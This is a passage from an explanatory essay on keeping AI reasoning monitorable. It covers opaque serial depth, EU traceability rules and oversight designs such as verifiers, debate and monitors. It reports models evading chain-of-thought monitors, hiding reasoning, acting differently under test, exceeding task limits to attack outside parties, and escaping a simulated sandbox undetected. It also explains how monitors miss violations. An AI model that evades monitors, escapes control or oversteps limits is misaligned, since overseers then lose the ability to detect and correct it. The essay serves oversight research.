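Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a model actually does. It can also miss communication between agents, because agents might share parts of their internal memory without adding much depth. Redwood suggests that companies report such sharing separately. Companies could also measure how well a model performs without a chain of thought. If a new design improved that performance much more than past experience would predict from the model's overall progress, that would suggest the model was doing more of its reasoning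 out of sight.

The proposal would not forbid anything. A company could report an enormous increase in depth, publish a policy of putting performance first, and still comply. But other researchers and governments would learn of the decision while the company could still easily reverse it.

### Traceability in European law

The European Union's AI Act also requires "traceability", but in a weaker sense, and only for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 12*, published by the European Commission, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use. A system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must at least record when each use started and ended, which database it searched,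 what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications. The log might record that the system received a CV at 10:02, which version of the model read it, that the system recommended rejection, and that a recruiter agreed. An investigator could reconstruct these events without learning why the system recommended rejection. Article 12 does not require reasoning to be recorded, so a system that reasoned entirely in latent form could still comply.

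*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and timestamps are also inadequate because they may not reveal confusion between people and AI systems about who is responsible for what, which causes many serious failures. Better records of how people delegate and supervise work would help, but they would not show how the model reached its conclusions.

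The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The duty to make output interpretable comes closest to requiring readable reasoning, but it takes into account which "interpretation tools and methods" are available. The article therefore does not seem to require a method for reading latent reasoning if none exists.

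None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring. For AI in products such as medical devices, they are due to apply from August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for these models must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when a model stops reasoning in text. A report at release also comes too late to influence the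 choice of design, whereas Redwood's disclosures would start with prototypes.

### Microsoft's code and the problem of competition

Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft proposed stricter rules for its own models in September 2026, releasing a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide them from 2027. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant to keep them from taking dangerous measures to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code in training after six weeks of public comment. He called a July attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging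 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "a warning shot".

The rule about communication seems firmer than the Frontier Model Forum's norm on designs, which applies only when all else is equal, but the rule may not cover reasoning. A model could reason in latent form and then explain its conclusions in plain English, and Anthropic's experiments show why an overseer might not trust that explanation.

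Restraint by one company may also achieve little if its competitors don't share it. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Suppose two companies could each cut the cost of running their models by a fifth by switching to latent reasoning. If neither switches, both keep their customers and their readable models. If only one switches, it can undercut the other, so each has a reason to switch first even if both would prefer that neither did.

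In September 2026, researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called this "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that confused reporting might start a "race into unmonitorability", which he wanted to prevent. According to TNW, both men had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring the chain of thought as OpenAI's main bet, but quotes Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI had reported the decline in monitorability, as the 2025 paper recommended, but released the model anyway. This suggests that companies may accept a norm of disclosing such declines before they accept one of holding models back.

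Pachocki's worry about a race shows that even people inside a company accused of starting one have an incentive to coordinate. His colleague Micah Carroll has said that agreement is in everyone's interest, according to The Stack. Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, national laws and international treaties. They say the choice depends on the "monitorability tax", meaning what developers give up to keep reasoning readable compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, public test results and pressure from customers might be enough. If it is large, a company would probably need assurance that its rivals, including those in other countries, were accepting it too.

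Any such agreement would need a way to detect violations, since a company could switch to latent reasoning without its customers noticing. Delaney and colleagues want governments to start developing ways to verify compliance now, before anyone knows how large the tax will be. They also want researchers to look for ways to monitor and control the designs that may replace today's, in case the effort to keep reasoning readable fails.

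## The view that ideas may come from anywhere if they are checked before use

If AI reasoning stops being readable, overseers could still let the AI look for ideas by any method and use only those that pass a check, as the proof-hunting program does.

Philosophers of science make a similar division. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, meaning how someone comes to have an idea, from the *context of justification*, meaning the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it accounted for the compounds that benzene forms. Popper, whose account of guessing and criticism Deutsch adopted, had drawn much the same line in 1934, holding that logic has a place in testing ideas but not in having them.

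For AI, this means oversight could control which ideas are accepted without restricting how a system finds them. The system could have the open space of ideas that Deutsch demands, or use the inhuman methods that Silver and Sutton expect, and people would still decide what to do with the results.

The comparison with science is imperfect because a chemist's daydream can't do anything until someone acts on it, whereas an AI agent with an internet connection can act while it is still thinking. Developers would therefore have to isolate it, like the proof searcher, while it looks for ideas. The source of an idea also matters when checks are incomplete, as they usually are. Suppose a drug passes a trial that looks for 50 side effects. That is good evidence of safety if the drug came from an honest chemist, but much weaker evidence if it came from a poisoner who had read the list.

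### Separate systems for planning, judging and acting

In 2023, Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed what he called the *open agency model*. He contrasted it with a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans that may be secret, and carries them out itself. An open agency divides this work:

1. People describe a task to several AI models, which propose many different plans.
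2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one with their help.
3. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a deadline.
4. Independent monitors report on the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler separates roles without limiting ability, so a model of any strength could fill any role. He thinks the arrangement suits long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent may work well for driving a car, where decisions have to be quick.

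One system has to carry out another's plan, so the planner must write the plan down. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. People can therefore trace the plan, but not necessarily the thinking behind it. A plan for a factory might include the exact date for pouring the foundations but not the planner's reasons for preferring that site.

The protection depends on the critics making different mistakes. If two critics each miss one bad plan in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. If a company builds both from the same model, they may miss the same plans, in which case the second critic adds nothing. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in software that enforces security rules. Its method calculates an upper limit on the chance of a violation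 that holds however the errors are related. For the two critics, that limit would be one in 100.

A reader commenting on *The open agency model* points out that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part behaves well, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. The goals of large organisations can also be very hard to change. Drexler relies on budgets, deadlines and constant monitoring to prevent this, but whether they would work depends on the organisation.

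### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want mathematical guarantees instead of critics' opinions. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right. If it can't prove this outright, it may instead put a limit on the probability of a violation.

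None of this depends on how developers made the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. People need to be able to trust the world model, and ideally understand it, but this may be much easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than the strategy of a strong player.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because users or the AI itself may deliberately look for mistakes in the safety analysis, a risk that a river doesn't pose to a bridge.

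They grade each part of the approach by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from none at all to one that captures everything people might want in every situation. The best verifier would produce a proof short enough for a person to read, but they consider this unnecessary because people can instead inspect the proof checker, which can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

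The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme to develop such methods, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple called the combination of model, specification and verifier a "gatekeeper" and hoped to build an international consensus that the most advanced AI should be used only behind one. In the 2026 version, Ammann says such a consensus has become less likely. Because general AI models improved faster than expected, the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

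### A new schedule for a power grid

Both versions of the plan also mention electricity grids. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes grid operators as rightly very cautious, with automated systems that follow fixed rules, such as turning on backup power when the voltage drops. According to the University of Oxford, a lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from letting AI coordinate devices such as electric cars and home batteries.

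Suppose a grid operator asks an AI for a cheap way to meet tomorrow's two-hour evening peak in demand. The grid has two gas plants, a wind farm, a battery that can run at full power for two hours, and a cable from a neighbouring country. The numbers are invented.

The world model lists how much power each source can supply, with demand between 850 and 950 megawatts and wind farm output between 100 and 250. The specification requires the available power to cover demand throughout the peak, and to still do so if any one source fails. The verifier checks the worst case, with the highest demand and the least wind.

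| Available power (megawatts) | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant A | 400 | 400 |
| Gas plant B | 300 | 300 |
| Battery | 200 | 200 |
| Wind farm | 100 | 100 |
| Cable, on standby | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Total if the largest source fails | 600 | 1,000 |
| Highest demand | 950 | 950 |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

The first proposal saves money by not reserving the cable. It provides enough power if everything works, but would leave the grid 350 megawatts short if gas plant A failed. The verifier rejects it and reports this case to the AI, which then proposes keeping the cable on standby. More wind or lower demand would only make it easier to supply enough power, so one calculation covers every evening that the world model allows.

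The AI may find the schedule by any method, including reasoning entirely in latent form, copying a schedule from another country, or guessing. But it can submit only a list of sources and amounts, so it cannot include a computer program or a persuasive argument. The operator's usual equipment then carries out the accepted schedule.

A real schedule would cover many more plants and also limit the load on every power line. Replacing the schedule with a neural network that adjusts the grid from moment to moment would be harder still. Ammann says an exact proof that such a network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible. Instead, an AI could search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that guarantees stability and is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest when the grid is running normally and always falls after a disturbance,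 like the height of a ball in a bowl. If such a function exists, the grid must return to normal.

### An AI that writes the program but does not run it

In the grid example, the operator has to go back to the AI for each new schedule. Under the "mediated control" that Rivelli describes in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025), the AI would instead write a scheduling program that engineers could test and then use every day without the AI. The AI designs algorithms, people decide whether to use them, and ordinary computers run them. In some cases people could follow the procedure themselves.

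Rivelli points out that surgeons and pilots use checklists because human thinking is unreliable. Language models are also unreliable because they choose their words partly by chance, so he thinks it would be paradoxical to hand critical systems over to them. But the same unpredictability is useful for finding new designs.

He requires the AI to build its programs out of modules that engineers can test separately, and to explain what each module does and why. He also wants engineers to prove the most critical modules correct where possible, and to monitor the whole program while it runs. If the decision affects society, he thinks elected bodies or voters should make it.

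Rivelli puts too much weight on whether a program is *deterministic*, that is, whether the same input always gives the same output. A language model that always picked its most probable next word would be deterministic, but no easier to understand. Rivelli concedes that the only way to predict what some simple deterministic programs will do is to run them. His proposal is attractive because people can read, test and sometimes prove things about an ordinary program. The AI's explanations might be misleading, as a chain of thought can be, but engineers can compare them with the code.

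He also admits that a program able to manage the climate or the world economy might be too complicated for anyone to understand, or that only neural networks might be able to do the job. He would therefore use mediated control mainly where safety matters most and accept that it may sometimes perform less well.

### An AI that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that does not pursue goals in the world. This *Scientist AI* would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. Developers would train it to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, rather than to achieve something, as they train an agent to do.

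People could use a Scientist AI for research or as a guardrail for other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed to shut down a gas plant, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause a blackout. The guardrail would block the action if the probability were above a limit people had chosen.

An AI that only makes predictions can still influence events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election may persuade the candidate's supporters to stay home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore sometimes ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or can't affect anything. It then couldn't make its forecasts come true by publishing them.

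They also want people to be able to ask for the reasons behind any answer, and then for the reasons behind those reasons. This requires more than checking the result, so their proposal is partly an argument for readable reasoning.

Users can still pursue their own goals with an AI that has none. Someone could ask a Scientist AI how to make a poison, or connect its answers to a program that acts on them. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the AI to block dangerous answers, but that copy would need to be good at recognising harm.

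### Debate before a weaker judge

In all these designs, someone has to judge a claim that may be too difficult for them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about such a claim in front of a judge. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one system says that 10,000 pages of accounts contain no errors, and the other says that page 6,212 contains an addition error. The judge needs to check only that page. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explains that the 2018 proposal used the mathematics of computation to show how a weak judge could settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

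A dishonest debater might hide an error by dividing a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, so that even an honest opponent who knows something is wrong can't find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a different kind of debate. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true.

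They prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a "stable" argument made of steps that can be settled. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the estimates would not change its conclusion much. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover. But the method can't distinguish true claims from false ones if the arguments for them are unstable, so it rejects both and would lose some good ideas. For example, if nobody can put the judgement behind move 37 into words, a debate might reject moves like it.

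Holland and colleagues show that a debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. A debater can usually choose among several true arguments, and can use that choice to influence the judge on another matter. A system that honestly defended a grid schedule might pick examples that made one electricity supplier look good. In their model, the extra information a debater can pass on grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for small biases that persist across rounds, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

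All these results assume that the judge gets the final, small question right, and only experiments can show how often people do.

### What a specification leaves out

The two rules for the grid don't cover the country at the other end of the cable. If demand there also peaks at the same hour, the accepted schedule could cause a blackout in that country. The verifier would not have made a mistake, because neither rule required it to check for this.

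A check can work very well on what it covers. In 2026, Google DeepMind used AI to prove security properties of parts of Signal, a protocol for private messages. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the system found no new flaws in those parts and correctly failed to verify older versions with known flaws. But the project did not cover the whole Signal app, so the proofs don't rule out flaws elsewhere in it.

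Specifying good behaviour in general is much harder, since nobody has a full definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every possible case. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also need some formal statement of what an AI should do. They add that narrow rules can already be useful, such as a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

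Dalrymple's plan for ARIA gives a broader rule, which limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This would protect the neighbouring country, as long as the world model included it. The rule is less helpful when doing nothing is also dangerous, because an AI that did nothing during a blackout would still satisfy it.

Writing the rules down at least lets outsiders look for omissions before anyone uses the system. Ammann expects this scrutiny to become the main work of oversight, because as AI makes proofs easier to produce, whether people can trust a result will depend mostly on the specification and the assumptions behind it. This is a good reason to use such checks for grids and message protocols, where engineers know most of what can go wrong. It is much less reassuring for an AI that advises a government on any question.

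### Proposals that exploit the check

A powerful AI may find gaps in a specification even if harm is not its goal. Suppose the operator adds a rule that no customer may lose power for more than 30 minutes. The cheapest schedule might then cut everyone off for 29 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

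Mistakes in the world model cause similar trouble. If the cable can carry only 300 megawatts, not 400, and gas plant A failed, the revised schedule would provide 900 megawatts for a demand of up to 950. A person might never choose a schedule that relies so heavily on the cable. An AI that compares millions of schedules to find the cheapest will tend to choose one that looks safe because of a mistake in the model. The better the AI is at searching, the more accurate the model and the specification have to be. An AI that wanted a blackout would look for such mistakes on purpose, like the poisoner with the list of side effects.

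One remedy is to require proofs instead of tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a proof only shows that the rules are met, and the rules may not match what people want.

Cautious assumptions also help. If engineers aren't sure of the cable's capacity, they can set it at 250 megawatts in the world model and accept that they will reject some good schedules. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it then gains nothing by optimizing further.

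Overseers could also read the AI's reasoning where it is readable. If the AI noted that the cable's limit looks wrong but that the verifier will accept it, overseers would learn more from that note than from the schedule. Traceability therefore still has value when results are checked, but overseers depend on it less the more complete the check is.

### Systems that keep acting

An AI that controls the grid continuously, unlike one that only plans tomorrow's schedule, will keep meeting conditions that nobody considered when they approved it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how this weakens a guarantee. If the world model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof based on it holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

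Suppose the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in each half hour. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 99.5% over a day (48 half hours), but that figure falls to about 17% over a year (17,520 half hours). A blackout isn't necessarily likely, since the controller may cope even if the model is wrong, but a single approval is very little evidence of what will happen by the end of the year.

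Operators could let each approval expire after a day and repeat the check. They could also have a monitor compare the grid with the world model while the AI is running. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for agents built on language models, describes a system called ProbGuard that learns from records of an agent's past behaviour and warns when the agent may be heading for an unsafe state. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that correct their own world models as conditions change, while keeping those models in a form that people can analyse mathematically. This is a research plan, and people would need some assurance that each correction was right.

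A warning is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Turning off a power grid's controller could cause the blackout that the operator wants to avoid. Dalrymple's plan therefore includes a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees. Ammann wants engineers to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single system. Designers can then make the main controller as inventive as they like, provided it never puts the grid in a state from which the backup can't recover. The monitor has to intervene before that point, and because trouble on a grid can spread in seconds, it will usually have to act without waiting for a person.

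## Whether capability depends on reasoning people cannot read

If AI reasoning inevitably becomes harder to read as it improves, overseers will have to rely heavily on checking results. Silver and Sutton expect reasoning to change in roughly this way, because they doubt that human language is the best medium for machine thought. Researchers can test the idea by measuring how much hidden reasoning a design allows, how well models perform with and without written steps, and how much of a burden it is to make them write more.

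### The longest hidden computation

The argument that hard problems force a model to write things down depends on how many steps the model can do between one token and the next. Counting layers gives a rough answer, but some kinds of layer do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a measure from the theory of computation. They treat a neural network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so the measure is the circuit's *depth*, the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output.

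Their example is a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four artificial neurons each, and puts out one number:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. This takes two steps.
2. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the four results by weights (one step), adds the four products (two steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add their sums), and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). This takes four steps.
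3. The output multiplies the four new results by weights (one step) and adds them (two steps). This takes three steps.

The depth is therefore nine. A much wider network would be only a little deeper. With 1,000 neurons in each layer, every addition would take ten steps instead of two, so the total depth would be 25.

The *opaque* serial depth is the length of the longest path through the network that avoids every point where people can read the information being passed along. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so the path runs from the text so far to the next token. Many circuits can compute the same thing, and the formal definition uses the shallowest. It excludes extremely large circuits, because a table listing the answer to every possible input would be very shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any qualifying circuit gives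 an upper limit on the depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such limits by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model can handle. Each model's name includes its approximate size in billions of parameters (the numbers set during training).

| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

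The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the largest model's limit.

Other designs differ far more:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Grows with the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next | Grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
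| Latent chain of thought | Grows with the number of layers times the number of latent steps |
| Lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit, because the model can keep building on what it stored earlier |

If one pass through a model has a depth of 10,000, 50 latent steps in a row would have a depth of about 500,000. But developers can also save computing power without adding depth. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only part of its network for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to estimate that one such model has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token.

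All these results depend on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that companies could apply before they train a model. Roughly, a point in the computation counts as readable if it outputs ordinary tokens whose meaning the model first learned from human-readable material, and nobody has since repurposed those tokens to carry another kind of data. The rule deliberately ignores the effects of later reinforcement learning. A model could therefore have a low opaque serial depth by this rule and still write gibberish, so the researchers want companies to also test monitorability directly.

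### Looping the layers

A model with *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This gives it more steps of computation without more parameters. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step calculation, a model with 100 layers had to write at least nine tokens. If it went through its layers five times before each token, it could do 500 steps per token and would need to write only one.

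Looping layers a fixed number of times multiplies their depth by that number, but the model still has to produce a token after the last loop. With a latent chain of thought, the hidden computation can keep growing for as long as the model thinks. The number of loops therefore matters a great deal. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow slowly if developers only enlarge ordinary transformers. They are much more worried about designs that can carry a hidden state through an entire text.

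### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see the model as the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The technology news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, this design lets models think longer before they write each token. It seems to make them more capable, but overseers can learn less from a sparser chain of thought.

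In response to concerns about the design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted by Sheffield and colleagues). If this counts every loop, Astra is far shallower than a long latent chain of thought. But we can learn little from the statement about how Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice as much, both would fit the statement, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

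OpenAI did confirm that Astra was harder to monitor, reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its own tests (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. The researchers found no sign that it was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

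Astra also had much more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI gave it more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to change its reasoning in some way. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These results undercut a reassurance OpenAI had given about six months earlier. In March 2026, it had reported that models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew that someone was monitoring it, and had concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

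On many other safety tests, Astra did better than Sol. It was harder to trick into breaking its rules, and less likely to delete data or make unauthorised purchases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Axios wrote that AI models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

The two trends are hard to separate, because a monitor that relies partly on the chain of thought will raise fewer flags if a model writes less that looks suspicious. The number of flags is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the number of purchases or deleted files, which observers can verify without reading the model's reasoning. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a November OpenAI study,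 six models wrote down such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

Astra also did not do better on every test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models would stay within the limits of a simulated cybersecurity task. Astra completed an attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers stated the limits more explicitly. Astra's chain of thought often showed that it had recognised the limits before going past them, so reading it could still reveal something important.

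### A new design or simply a better model

Astra may have moved away from readable reasoning because OpenAI chose a design that needs less of it. According to Understanding AI, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, including Tomek Korbak, had been warning that the company might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. If the design choice is the cause, OpenAI could have kept its models easier to monitor by not changing the design.

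On the other reading, any sufficiently improved model would have become harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues this using *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity during a model's initial training on text, and draganover finds that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without writing out their reasoning. This makes sense because a textbook may give an answer with no working, and a model that can quickly work out the answer internally will predict the next token better.

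OpenAI's November 2026 study supports parts of both readings. Its researchers examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. They measured how well models can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. OpenAI found four influences:

- Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought.
- Some changes in design also improve it.
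- Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.
- Training on text written by other models can do so too.

The finding about reinforcement learning is a little surprising, because OpenAI reported in March that models' control decreased with additional training after the initial stage. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, in which case developers could influence it by changing the rewards.

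Neither measurement is the same as monitorability, because a model that can solve a problem silently might still write out its reasoning whenever it has the chance. According to Инк, models with more control were not always better at evading monitoring. The rise from 16.1% to 60.9% therefore shows that Astra has a potentially dangerous ability, but not that it is four times as likely to escape notice.

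Evidence from other companies also makes Astra look less exceptional. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. *Astra is hard to monitor* takes a middle position. It objects to claims that Astra no longer reasons in words and shares Pachocki's fear that such claims could start a race, but it also criticises OpenAI for playing down how much monitorability has been lost.

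Most plausibly, better prediction would have reduced monitorability anyway, and looping, if The Information is right, reduced it further. Even draganover says that looping can add to the effect. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to compare two models that differed only in whether they looped. Without such a comparison, outsiders could check whether Astra reasons silently much better than expected from its perplexity. draganover wants every leading company to publish the figures needed for this check, as OpenAI has begun to do.

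The decline has also continued. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### The British findings

AISI tests models from several companies before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that it judges monitorability by a model's actions, outputs and any other evidence, as well as its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

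To measure hidden reasoning, the researchers gave models maths problems without letting them write any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

This weakens the argument that models need to write down any dangerous plan. That argument never covered harmful actions that take little thought, and models can now work out more silently. Astra still may not be able to silently devise every plan that takes a person 40 minutes. A maths problem may need a few clever insights, whereas a plan to copy a model to outside computers may involve hundreds of small decisions that depend on what happened before. But developers can no longer assume that they can monitor a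 task through a model's written reasoning just because people find the task moderately hard.

The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected version of the environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm about three times as often as earlier models. That comparison excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The researchers tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all attempts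 that required the most complicated actions.

This result matters for the dispute because the monitor had no reasoning to read. More capable models are also getting better at acting without raising suspicion, so restoring a fully readable chain of thought would solve only part of the problem. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for catching misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that monitoring is more important because nobody can yet guarantee that models will behave as intended.

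### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

An earlier AISI test raised doubts about whether more readable reasoning always helps. The institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of GPT-6 Astra at work in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

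OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why this happened or say how many records the comparison included, so the exact figures may not mean much. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. AISI also points out that models from the same family may miss similar problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

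*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings. The British result is therefore a reason to choose the monitor carefully, but not to stop monitoring the chain of thought. A developer could also run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning together, and respond if either raised an alarm. In the British test, this combination would have missed at most 19% of the violations, though it would probably have produced more false alarms.

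### The monitorability tax

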